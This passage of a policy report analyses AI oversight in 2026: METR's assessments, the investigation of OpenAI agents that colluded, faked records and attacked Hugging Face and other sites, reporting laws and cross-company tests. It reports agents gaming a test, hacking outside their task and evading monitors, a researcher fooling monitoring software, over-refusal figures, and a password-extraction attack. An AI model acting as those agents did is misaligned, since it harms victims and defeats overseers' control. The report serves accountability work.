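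De Mooy would add a firm deadline to each review. Once it passed, the developer could release the model unless the government invoked a specific legal power and gave its reasons. Developers would get a written explanation and a right of appeal, and the public would get yearly figures on the number of models reviewed, the length of the reviews and their outcomes. Officials could add all of this to the framework now, but they could also remove it later without telling anyone, so the time limit and the right of appeal belong in a statute.

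Rasser's proposal for such a statute would turn CAISI into an independent agency with protected funding and fixed terms for its leaders. The agency would normally have 30 days to review a model before release. For an urgent threat, it could carry out a 72-hour review and order temporary measures, then publish a written decision within 30 days. The measures would match the danger, so a narrow way around the safeguards might require only a repair and closer monitoring, while a severe threat could justify withdrawing the model. Orders would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines, and developers could challenge them in court.

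Rasser answers the objection that nobody can properly test a frontier model in 72 hours by saying that the agency would only have to check a specific claim, using what it had already learned from the earlier review. That would have suited the Fable 5 case well, because Amazon had reported a particular method. A competent team with access to the model could probably have established within three days whether other public models could do the same thing. A claim that a model was secretly sabotaging its users' work would be much harder to settle in that time.

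An independent agency would also face political pressure, since Congress can cut its budget and presidents usually find ways to influence appointments. But a president who wanted to punish a company would need a written finding that could withstand a court challenge. The Center for American Progress also wants Congress to be able to override a restriction. That would be a useful last resort, though lawmakers might use it to protect a dangerous product made in their own state.

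None of these reviews would work without more testers. Rasser put CAISI's staff at roughly 30 in July, and the AP put its budget at $10 million a year. The think tank IFP estimates that a properly equipped centre would cost about $84 million. If Congress adopted De Mooy's deadline without paying for the staff to meet it, developers could release models before the government had finished testing them.

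## Non-profit evaluators working inside AI companies

Government institutes mostly test a model shortly before or after its release. By then the developer's own staff may have used it for months, and some of the most capable models are never released to the public. To study the risks inside a company, an outsider needs access to its internal models, records and staff. METR, the non-profit that keeps the public list of company safety policies, studies these risks at several companies. It sometimes works with Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems that might act against their users.

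### Six conditions of a useful assessment

The value of an outside assessment depends mainly on its scope, the evaluators' access, time and payment, who controls the text, and whether the evaluators are free to publish. The scope is the set of questions, dates and models they may examine. A company can set a narrow scope so that the evaluators report honestly, but only on the questions it minds least. Access means being able to run the models, read the records and talk to staff. If the company chooses which records to share, the evaluators can't easily tell what is missing, so they need enough time to notice the gaps and ask for more.

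Control over the text is the power to change or delete passages, while freedom to publish is the right to release findings at all and to tell readers when the company has cut something. METR lacked this freedom in its early work on OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, because confidentiality agreements gave it no right to tell outsiders what it had found. It later asked people not to call that work an audit.

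An evaluator paid by a company has a reason to please it. METR takes no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. Most of its funding comes from donations from foundations and individuals. AISI also supports it, and a small part of its income comes from a contract with the European AI Office. METR's *Updates* reports commitments of about $71 million over the six months to August 2026, so METR can afford to turn a company down. But it accepts free use of the companies' models, and it still needs each company's permission to work inside it.

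### A pilot with four companies

In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot assessment of the risks from AI agents that companies use internally. (An agent is an AI system that carries out long tasks by itself, using software tools.) According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and to unpublished information, such as how their own staff used the models.

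METR asked what these agents were capable of, whether they would attempt harmful actions, and whether the attempts could succeed despite the companies' monitoring and other safeguards. It used information from the companies, standard tests and eight open-ended challenges, one of which was to hack METR's own systems. It also collected cases of real misbehaviour, including some that companies had reported privately. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May, documented 44 incidents in which agents had acted against their users' intentions. In some, the agents had faked results or broken out of test environments.

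METR's main finding was that agents at the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run by themselves without any human knowing or permitting it. They could not have hidden a large one from a company actively looking for it, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

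To answer the question about safeguards, a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the monitoring software with modest effort, but the monitors would have caught this almost at once if they had also been reading the researcher's notes. Monitors could read the chain of thought of models at the time in much the same way, so METR judged that it would be very hard for those models to disable the monitors.

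Some of the evidence came from the companies' own statements. For example, they told METR that they had not deliberately trained their models' chains of thought to look readable. METR's own experiments on misleading reasoning strengthen the conclusion, but an outsider would need to inspect the training itself to be sure.

METR considers regular assessments of a whole company more promising than the usual assessment of one model at its release. METR has a good case, because an agent with access to a company's computers can do damage before it is released. Assessing four companies together probably also made it easier for each to take part, since none had to publish bad news alone.

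### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, two months after METR published its report, agents at OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform where developers store and share AI models and data. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to work separately but collaborated instead. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood and published on 26 August, gives an outside account of what the agents did.

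About 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. They shared ideas for cheating on the test, divided up the work and formed large joint projects. About 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face. Roughly 95% of the agents in the attack ran on an unreleased research model, and about 5% ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public could already use.

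Early accounts, including The Decoder's in July, said the agents had broken in to steal the test's answers. The investigators found that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored, so a company that responded only by locking the answers away would not have removed the main reason for the break-in. Finding this out required reading the agents' reasoning, which Hugging Face could not do from its side of the attack.

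The agents often wrote that the attack lay outside their task. One refused to take part, and others limited what they did, but ethical doubts rarely changed their behaviour. An agent considered alerting a human in three to six cases, but none did. The test itself contributed. Its designers estimate that 30–40% of the target programs can't be broken into in the intended way, which gives agents assigned to those programs a strong reason to look for another way to pass.

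OpenAI took at least a week from the first problematic behaviour to realise that its own models were responsible, according to The Decoder. By then, Hugging Face had contacted the FBI.

### What OpenAI allowed

METR published a proposal for investigating such incidents on 28 July and agreed terms with OpenAI the next day. Readers can use The Decoder's summary of the proposal to compare what METR thought investigators needed with what METR got.

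| What METR's proposal asked for | What OpenAI provided |
|---|---|
| The ability to run every model involved | GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the research model behind most of the attack |
| Complete transcripts, or the means to reconstruct the incident | About 1,300 transcripts, with slightly over 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the main message board |
| Interviews with staff | In-depth conversations with nine researchers |
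| Searches of the training data | None, since the origin of the behaviour in training was out of scope |
| Weeks or months for a full investigation | Six days on site, in three visits |

OpenAI told the investigators that it had deactivated and encrypted the research model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't use it either. This was a sensible precaution, but it also made the best evidence unavailable. Investigators who can run a model can change one condition at a time and see whether the behaviour returns, which they can't do with transcripts alone.

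OpenAI also set the period the investigators could examine, from 26 June to 13 July. It said a model gained administrator access to an internal system on the first date, and the final meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on the second. Nearly all the records came from 7 July or later. The investigators could not look into the agents' use of unauthorised message boards during training since May, or their continued break-ins to OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, though OpenAI had publicly acknowledged both.

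Six of the seven questions in the agreement resembled questions in METR's proposal. OpenAI asked for the seventh, on whether the test's design had contributed to the misbehaviour. The question was fair and the answer useful, though a company might also welcome an answer that partly blames a test. The agreement excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security damage, and the company's own investigation and repair plans. The report can therefore explain what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner.

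### What six days could and could not establish

Three investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, originally planned to spend two days at OpenAI. They began with about 80 transcripts and received roughly 200 more during the first visit. OpenAI later estimated that these transcripts held only about 30% of the activity the investigators were trying to study. It invited them back twice and, for the last visit, gave them a much fuller set, selected by a simple search that they could check.

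The investigators learned only on their third visit that some agents had put false entries in the records of their own work. They eventually found such entries in at least 96 transcripts. All were small tests that were easy to spot, but a report based on the first visit would not have included them. OpenAI deserves credit for inviting the investigators back, but an investigation shouldn't depend on the company agreeing twice that the investigators need more time.

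Three investigators had six days to review over a thousand transcripts, many of them millions of words long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. Those agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but they made errors that the investigators did not catch for some time. They also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an attacking agent's behaviour was malicious and deceptive. METR noticed no lies by the model but was not confident that it would have detected them.

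This is a serious weakness, which METR openly acknowledges. More time on site would have allowed more checking by hand, but three people could not realistically have read everything. A second model from another developer would have been a useful check, but OpenAI may not have wanted a competitor's system to process its records. The broad findings, such as how many agents communicated, rest on simple searches as well as the model's judgement. The claims about the agents' motives deserve less confidence because they depend more on the model's judgement.

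### Credits, redactions and the right to say so

METR took no payment from OpenAI for the investigation, but estimates that it used about $400,000 worth of free credits for running the company's models. That is less than 1% of the money METR had raised in the previous six months, so it is unlikely to have bought any goodwill. METR's practical dependence on OpenAI was greater than the figure suggests. The investigators could finish the analysis only because OpenAI raised the limit on how fast they could use the model, from 40 million tokens a minute to 400 million. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.)

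OpenAI had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, but METR and Redwood had secured an exception at the start that let them outline the scope and terms of their work. They then negotiated wording with OpenAI to mark where it had made cuts. OpenAI also limited the public report to 30 direct excerpts from the models' reasoning, to protect its intellectual property. The private version had over 100, and the investigators paraphrased some of the others in the public report.

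The report opens with a redaction summary stating that, except where the text notes otherwise, OpenAI "redacted no additional information that was important to our conclusions." Every outside assessment should include such a statement, because without one readers can't tell whether the worst findings have been removed. But the statement can't cover events that the investigators were not allowed to examine, and some of the marked redactions matter. OpenAI removed part of the explanation of how it had trained and used the research model, which other researchers would want when studying why the model behaved as it did.

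### The charge that OpenAI dictated the terms

Fortune (2026) asked why the investigators had only six days on site, why OpenAI limited them to the attack on Hugging Face, and why they could not access the model most responsible for it. Some commentators would not call the result independent, because OpenAI could edit the text and could decline to invite METR again.

In September, Senator Richard Blumenthal asked OpenAI about its restrictions on independent investigators, according to midian182's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Axios reports that Senator Josh Hawley also opened an inquiry and complained that the company had "redacted many important details" of the incident. He was referring to OpenAI's own report, which METR did not see before publication and could not correct.

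METR's work depends on good relationships with companies, and it knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from bringing in outsiders after the next incident. It acknowledges that this affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting the report. It says it stands by its claims and conclusions, and that OpenAI was forthcoming with answers and data.

The critics are right that OpenAI held the power. It chose the dates, had to agree to the questions and could cut any unpublished detail. METR also admits softening some passages, and readers can't tell which. Even so, METR was right to accept. As Platformer points out, OpenAI didn't have to publish so much or let outsiders in, so readers would probably otherwise have had only the company's account. The outside report also isn't flattering to OpenAI. It describes hundreds of OpenAI's agents knowingly attacking another company,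 and it corrected the early story about their motives.

METR's claim that the exercise set an "excellent precedent" is less convincing. Another company could now offer six days and a closed list of questions, and point out that METR had praised those terms. METR would have done better to praise OpenAI for letting investigators in while describing the terms as a minimum to improve on. Accepting the terms did at least lead to more access. Later in the year, staff from METR and Redwood spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring, and in October they reported finding several new weaknesses.

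### Wider access at Anthropic, and heavier redaction

Anthropic offered better terms when it had incidents of its own. A configuration mistake had let its Claude models take actions on the open internet during security tests, although they had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to investigate over eight weeks, with an option to extend. The agreement allows METR to read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and allows Anthropic's employees to share confidential information with METR.

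Permission for employees to talk to evaluators is valuable because staff often know which records to ask for, but they will be careful if they could lose their jobs for talking. One of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 told the Associated Press that the company had objected to how they communicated with METR, though OpenAI denied that the firings were about speaking out.

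Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive "employee-like access". EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team has six people, with company equipment and workspace. METR will publish its risk assessments, but Anthropic can require it to remove some sensitive findings. Anthropic reasons that it can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it would help criminals or competitors. Evaluators can see the evidence and tell the public what they conclude.

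A drawback of this approach, seen in its first results, is that the company can limit what evaluators publish. In November METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own AI research. METR could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said its aim was to protect confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR had the right to disclose that evidence had been removed, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

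Compared with the OpenAI investigation, METR saw more of Anthropic but could publish less of what mattered. This trade-off is probably common, because evaluators often most need the information that competitors most want. Anthropic may have had a good reason for the cuts, even on safety grounds, since publishing methods for faster AI research would speed up the whole race. But the cuts also protect its business, and outsiders cannot separate the two motives.

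METR adds that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other experts might well have interpreted it differently, but they will never see it. Anthropic could address this objection without publishing anything by letting a second evaluator, or AISI, read the full version and state whether it agrees. There is some precedent for publicly judging a company's redactions. When METR reviewed a risk report that Anthropic wrote about its own models in 2025, it found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked.

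### Is METR independent enough?

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised this access in September 2026 and compared it to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work inside a bank. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, SE Gyges (2026) argues that METR lacks the independence, staff and authority to do such a job. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw under the rules for financial auditors.

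Gyges is clearly right that METR lacks a government supervisor's authority. Anthropic can end METR's access, whereas a bank can't expel a supervisor who finds something embarrassing. The point about social ties is also fair, but harder to act on. The people who understand frontier models well enough to assess them have often studied or worked with the people who build them, and excluding them all would leave few evaluators. It would be better for more organisations to do this work, so that no single group of friends decides what the public hears. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio, a non-profit concerned with biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, and was in early talks with Hugging Face.

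The evidence doesn't support Gyges's further claim that the arrangement is suspicious enough to look like an attempt to evade oversight. A company trying to avoid scrutiny would be unlikely to let its staff share confidential information with investigators for eight weeks, or to let METR announce that most of the best evidence was missing. The danger is that legislators may later decide they needn't create a supervisor with legal powers because METR is already working inside the company.

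### What air-accident investigators can do

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates civil air accidents in the United States, has such powers. The law lets its investigators enter the accident site, take charge of the wreckage and inspect a company's records. The Board can also subpoena documents and testimony, so an airline can't decide which dates or questions the investigation covers. Major investigations often take a year or more.

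The NTSB invites the manufacturer and the airline to supply engineers, since nobody else knows the aircraft as well, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. The companies can propose findings, but the Board decides on the probable cause and publishes its report, which the companies have no right to edit.

The Board's treatment of trade secrets would suit AI particularly well. The law normally protects trade secrets, but the Board may disclose one to protect health and safety after giving the company a chance to object. This leaves the decision to the Board, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own objections.

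The NTSB cannot fine a company or ground an aircraft. It sends recommendations to regulators and others who can act on them. Accident victims cannot use its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages, so companies have less reason to dispute every sentence. An AI investigator might need similar limits, because engineers who expect their words to appear in a lawsuit will say as little as possible.

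The comparison has weaknesses. A plane crash is hard to miss, whereas OpenAI needed at least a week to recognise its own agents' attack. Legal duties to report incidents can help only after a company knows it has something to report. Aircraft also change slowly, so a finding from last year usually still applies, but a developer could replace an AI model several times during a year-long inquiry. An AI board would have to publish early findings within weeks and leave the deeper causes for later.

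After the Hugging Face attack, six House members from both parties proposed a different approach, according to an article carried by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Auditors accredited by the Commerce Department would conduct independent security audits of the most powerful models. Accreditation would stop companies from hiring unqualified friends as auditors, and regular audits might prevent some incidents. But the department forced Fable 5 off the market on disputed evidence, so the auditors would need protection from the government as well as from the companies.

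### Safe harbour for researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never get access to OpenAI's offices, so they can test only the products that the public uses. Even then, companies' terms of service usually forbid attempts to get round a model's safeguards, so a researcher may break the rules by testing whether a chatbot will help a stalker. The company could close the researcher's account or even sue. Few companies would want the publicity of suing an academic, but a careful university lawyer may still advise against the project.

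A safe harbour is a promise or a law that protects researchers who act in good faith. In March 2024 Shayne Longpre, Sayash Kapoor and other academics proposed a legal and a technical one in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*. Under the legal one, a company would promise not to take legal action against research that follows accepted rules for reporting flaws, and under the technical one, it would also promise not to suspend the accounts of people doing such research.

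The technical part is harder to deliver. Automated misuse detection can't easily distinguish researchers from criminals, because both send the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies let a trusted outside body, such as a university, approve researchers in advance, or offer a fair appeal to anyone who loses an account. Advance approval by outsiders also stops a company from admitting only the researchers it likes, which is a common complaint about companies' own access programmes.

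Software companies have long promised not to sue people who look for ordinary security flaws. AI developers have been slower to extend this promise to safety research. OpenAI widened its promise to cover research on model vulnerabilities and academic safety research after seeing an early draft of the proposal. Cohere, a Canadian developer, allowed people to stress-test and attack its service if they reported what they found, but did not explicitly promise not to sue them. In 2024, both policies left some doubt about what they covered. Many other developers protected traditional security research but did not clearly protect tests for problems such as racial bias or dangerous medical advice.

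A criminal could pose as a researcher to get the same protection. The usual remedy is to require researchers to leave other people's data alone, avoid causing harm and give the company time to fix a dangerous flaw before they publish it. That last condition needs a deadline so that the company cannot use it to delay publication indefinitely. A safe harbour written into law would be more reliable than a promise in a company's terms, which the company can rewrite at any time.

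Safe harbour can't replace inside access. No uninvited researcher could have studied the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had never released it. But researchers outside the companies can examine many harms that METR and the government institutes mostly don't study, including discrimination. They also don't have to worry about whether a company will invite them back.

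## Sharing warnings and reporting incidents

Outsiders can study a failure only after they know it has happened. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its model, or learns that its agents have broken into someone else's computers, may at first be the only one that knows. Its rivals' models may have the same flaw, the victim may need to repair its systems, and a government may need to warn others.

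### Who tells whom, and when

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) separates three activities that people often treat as one. Information sharing is the ongoing, mostly voluntary exchange of safety knowledge among developers, researchers, governments and civil society to prevent harm. Incident reporting means formally notifying a public authority after a particular event, normally within a deadline and because the law requires it. Incident response means stopping the event and repairing the damage as it unfolds. The company's own technical, legal and security teams do most of this, sometimes with outside help.

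Suppose a company finds a prompt that gets its model to explain how to grow a pathogen. Telling rival developers about the prompt is information sharing. If someone uses it and people fall ill, the company may have to send the government an incident report. Blocking the prompt and closing the user's account are part of the response.

The Forum warns that a rule written for one channel can damage another. Companies would tell rivals about fewer near misses if doing so created a duty to report them to a regulator. That is probably true, but having no such duty also suits the Forum's members, because a few companies would then know about many near misses that no government knew about. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) uses a wider definition of an incident that includes events that could have caused harm but did not. American aviation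 offers a compromise. Pilots can report near misses in confidence to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation regulator generally does not punish an accidental violation that a pilot has reported promptly.

### The Frontier Model Forum's agreement

In March 2025, all the Frontier Model Forum's member firms (Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) signed a voluntary agreement to warn each other about dangers specific to frontier AI. According to *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*, the Forum had spent the previous year working out with the firms' experts and lawyers what they could share. It had also tested the idea on a small scale by alerting researchers at other firms to flaws that Anthropic had published and to OpenAI's threat reports.

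The agreement covers three categories of information:

- Vulnerabilities are flaws in a model, such as a jailbreak (a way to get round its safeguards) or training data that an attacker has tampered with.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it, including details of who may be behind them.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause harm on a large scale, such as helping to develop weapons, hacking, or acting without human control.

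A company that finds something in one of these categories can choose to share a warning through a confidential system that the Forum built. The warning goes to the teams at other firms that work on defences against that danger. They may use it for nine purposes, all related to safety or security, including testing their models, improving safeguards, detecting attackers and planning for incidents. A firm that learns how a rival's model became good at hacking may therefore not use the information to make a more capable product.

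The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reports that members shared collections of jailbreaks, improved safety protocols and information about security flaws, and that this helped them make their models safer. The Forum also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test data on "dual-use" requests, such as a biology question that either a student or an attacker might ask. The Forum did not publish how many warnings members shared, how quickly the warnings arrived, or an example of a fix.

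Governments and civil society organisations receive nothing directly under the agreement. The Forum's founding mandate in 2023 included sharing with both, but in May 2026 it was still exploring how to share information with governments and planned to bring in other AI companies first. The Forum wrote in its slides for a workshop that month, published as NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), that it "is not involved in mandatory incident reporting."

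Outsiders therefore can't tell whether members share their worst findings or only the ones that do them little harm. The summer of 2026 would have been a good test, because agents that get round their limits and attack other companies clearly fall within the third category, and other members were building agents too. OpenAI may or may not have warned the other five firms before it told the public. The Forum could publish a yearly count of warnings in each category and the typical delay between discovery and warning, since neither figure would help an attacker.

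Companies have also used the channel for a more commercial purpose. Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three firms were using the Forum to detect Chinese competitors that copy models through distillation. This could improve safety, since a copy may lack the original's safeguards, but it also protects the firms' income, which may explain why such close rivals cooperated.

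### Competition law, trade secrets and fear of lawsuits

Competition law forbids rivals from agreeing on prices or on how much they will sell. Courts can also treat an exchange of sensitive business information as a step towards such an agreement. In the United States, a customer or competitor who wins such a case can collect three times their losses, so company lawyers are cautious about these exchanges.

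Sharing details of a jailbreak is unlikely to lead to a competition case, because the information doesn't help anyone raise prices. Sharing warnings about capabilities is riskier, because a company that tells rivals its next model can break into well-defended networks also reveals roughly how good the model is, and perhaps when to expect it. If the firms then agreed to hold back all such models until they had a remedy, they would be limiting what they sell, which is legally much riskier than exchanging information.

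Security companies faced a similar problem a decade earlier. In 2014 the American competition agencies said that properly designed sharing of technical data about cyber threats was unlikely to break antitrust law, and in 2015 Congress passed an exemption for it. The exemption's original term ended in September 2025, and Congress then extended it for short periods. Because it was written for attacks on computer systems, it may not cover sharing a prompt that gets a chatbot to give a recipe for a toxin.

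Competition law is an obstacle to some agreements among rivals, but it doesn't stop a company from warning a government, telling a victim or publishing what it has found. The Forum's members could also ask the US Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a particular arrangement.

Trade secrets are easier to handle. The owner of a secret loses legal protection by being careless with it, but sharing it under a confidentiality agreement normally counts as taking care. Firms that receive a warning under such an agreement, however, can't pass it on to a university or hospital that could use it.

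Fear of lawsuits is probably harder to overcome, because every warning is a dated record that the company knew about a danger. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* mentions OpenAI's first wrongful death lawsuit, over a teenager who had discussed suicide with ChatGPT for months. In a case like that, the family's lawyers would want any memo in which the company told rival firms that its model tends to agree with distressed users.

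A law could bar courts from using the memo as evidence while leaving the company liable for the harm itself. Victims would then have to prove in some other way what the company knew, which would put them at a real disadvantage. That disadvantage would be justified only if the protected warnings reached a government as well as competitors.

### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

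In the summer of 2025, two of the Forum's members, OpenAI and Anthropic, ran their internal safety tests on each other's released models. Both published their findings on 27 August. OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, and Anthropic tested GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. Each company relaxed some of the safeguards around its own models to keep them from interfering with the tests.

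One of the four subjects OpenAI tested was whether a model follows the developer's instructions when a user tries to override them. In one example, OpenAI gave Opus 4 a secret password and then asked for a poem whose first letters would spell it out, adding that the password was not "mushroom". Opus 4 wrote a poem that spelled "mushroom" instead. Both Claude models and o3 got perfect scores on that set of tests. In another test, however, Opus 4 identified the attack but still revealed its password.

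The Claude models resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini, although the grading software made some mistakes that counted against Claude. On factual questions, the Claude models refused to answer up to 70% of the time. The two OpenAI models refused less often but gave more false answers. It isn't obvious which is safer, since false answers can do harm but a model that rarely answers is of little use. In tests for scheming, such as deceiving people to reach a goal, o3 and Sonnet 4 did best. Opus 4 did worse when it was allowed to reason before answering.

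Anthropic looked at misuse, flattery, sabotage and models' attempts to preserve themselves. According to Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025), no model seemed seriously misaligned and o3 behaved most reliably. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing to help with misuse, including giving detailed instructions for making drugs. Engadget reported that every model except o3 flattered users to some degree.

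OpenAI concluded that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, tended to do best. VentureBeat reported that both companies had reached much the same conclusion. The evidence is mixed, because o4-mini is a reasoning model and Anthropic found it too willing to help with misuse. The conclusion was also convenient for OpenAI, which had launched GPT-5, with reasoning built in, a few weeks earlier. Anthropic's tests didn't include GPT-5, so its findings were partly out of date when they appeared.

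The scores aren't a sound basis for ranking the two companies. OpenAI developed some of its hardest prompts by attacking its own models, then used them on Claude, which may have weaknesses that those prompts miss. But a competitor has good reason to look for faults, so the good results it reports are more believable than a company's praise for its own product. The tests were also easy to arrange, since OpenAI could reach the Claude models through the same public interface as any customer.

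OpenAI and Anthropic do not appear to have published a second round of cross-tests, although both have since released far more capable models. Anthropic later withdrew OpenAI's access to its interface in a separate dispute, according to Techzine. Regular cross-tests would need a firmer basis, such as a clause in the Forum's agreement guaranteeing members access for safety testing even during disputes.

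### What the law requires

As of December 2026, AI companies' duty to report to governments comes mainly from California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and the European Union's AI Act. New York's RAISE Act is due to add a similar duty in January. Neither the Forum's agreement nor the cross-tests require a company to tell a government anything.

| Law | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it | Status in December 2026 |
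|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Death or injury from stolen or altered model weights or from loss of control of a model; harm from a catastrophic risk; or a model deceiving its developer to escape controls, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services; in urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | In force since January 2026 |
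| New York, RAISE Act | Largely the same events as in California | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred; 24 hours for an imminent risk | An office in the state's Department of Financial Services | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| EU, AI Act and code of practice | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of fundamental rights; under the code, serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay" in the Act; under the code, 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death and 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Duty in force since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |

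California defines a catastrophic risk narrowly, as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent could break into dozens of organisations without reaching either threshold. Deception by a model can be reportable even if nobody is injured, but not if it occurs in a test designed to provoke it. The European rules require reports of a wider range of incidents, particularly in cybersecurity, but they apply to companies that put their most capable models on the European market, and it is uncertain whether they cover a model used only inside an American company.

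Under all three laws, the reporting deadline depends on what the developer knows. None of them generally requires the developer to tell the victim.

### OpenAI's 19 published cases

By 16 October 2026 OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. The best known was the attack on Hugging Face. No law clearly required OpenAI to publish any of them. Some might have met California's test for deception, but the public can't tell whether OpenAI reported any of the 19 to the state, because companies report in confidence and the state's first anonymised summary is not due until 2027.

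Nineteen cases are also a small part of what the companies are examining. In late September Axios reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. The gap shows how much depends on OpenAI's choice of what to publish, but it doesn't prove that the company is hiding serious incidents, because many may turn out to be trivial or duplicates.

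Outsiders found some of the incidents first. Nolan reported one set of these findings on 9 September in *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say* (2026). Later that month, the research group Transluce told the Canadian government about crude and apparently unsuccessful attempts to hack Library and Archives Canada on 28 May and 9 June. Transluce thought the methods resembled those of OpenAI's agents but was not confident that OpenAI was responsible, according to ABC News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety* (2026).

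The takeover of DseWiki, a German-language coding forum, shows how OpenAI used its discretion over disclosing incidents. OpenAI's agents had been active there since mid-May and reportedly made more than 15,000 edits, turning part of the site into a place to communicate with each other. The company learned of this weeks before independent researchers made it public. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* quotes the company's explanation that the event was "similar to the ones we'd shared."

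That is a fair reason not to write a long public report on every similar case, but it does little to justify keeping quiet about this one, because the people who run DseWiki could not protect their site by reading about an attack on somebody else's. Gizmodo reported that OpenAI acknowledged it needed disclosure standards and promised to share a framework within weeks. The standard it adopts should treat telling the victim separately from telling the public.

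### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 was doing an exercise that required it to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was on a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the form there, indicating that it might have information about a killing. The site marked the tip as spam, and nobody forwarded it to detectives.

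Anthropic did not notice the incident at the time and made it public on 9 October, after reviewing unintended actions by its models. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic said it was changing its training to make such behaviour less likely.

None of the reporting duties in the table seems to have applied. Nobody was hurt, the model had not deceived Anthropic in order to escape its controls, and New York's law was not yet in force. Philadelphia is outside the three jurisdictions, though Anthropic is based in California. The harm was slight only because of a spam filter. A more convincing tip could have sent detectives after an innocent person, and for two months they would have had no reason to suspect that a machine had written it.

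A regulator doesn't need a formal report on every mistaken web form, but Anthropic knew which site its model had used and could easily have sent the police a short message as soon as it found the tip. Finding the tip sooner was harder, but Anthropic could have done it by checking after each exercise what its models had submitted to real websites.

### The Medicare breach

The breach of an Australian government portal in June 2026 was more serious. Emails the government released show who knew what and when. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the dates in Australian time.

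| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, which had been asked to research medical spending, hacks into a portal for Medicare statistics and retrieves public and non-public data |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the incident after a review covering billions of evaluation and training runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a Services Australia address meant for security tips from the public |
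| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check, almost 36 hours after it arrived |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the portal has a vulnerability |
| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator learn of the breach |

The agent lacked the usual safeguards of a public model. It had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian health body. In its email, OpenAI said the agent had read parts of the portal's program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. It offered to brief the agency and supply evidence, but it should have telephoned to report that its agent had hacked a foreign government.

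No AI law appears to have required OpenAI to tell Australia about the breach. Australia had no law requiring AI incidents to be reported, and its data breach law deals with personal information, which the agent apparently did not obtain. The breach took place outside the EU, caused no injury and came nowhere close to California's threshold for catastrophic harm.

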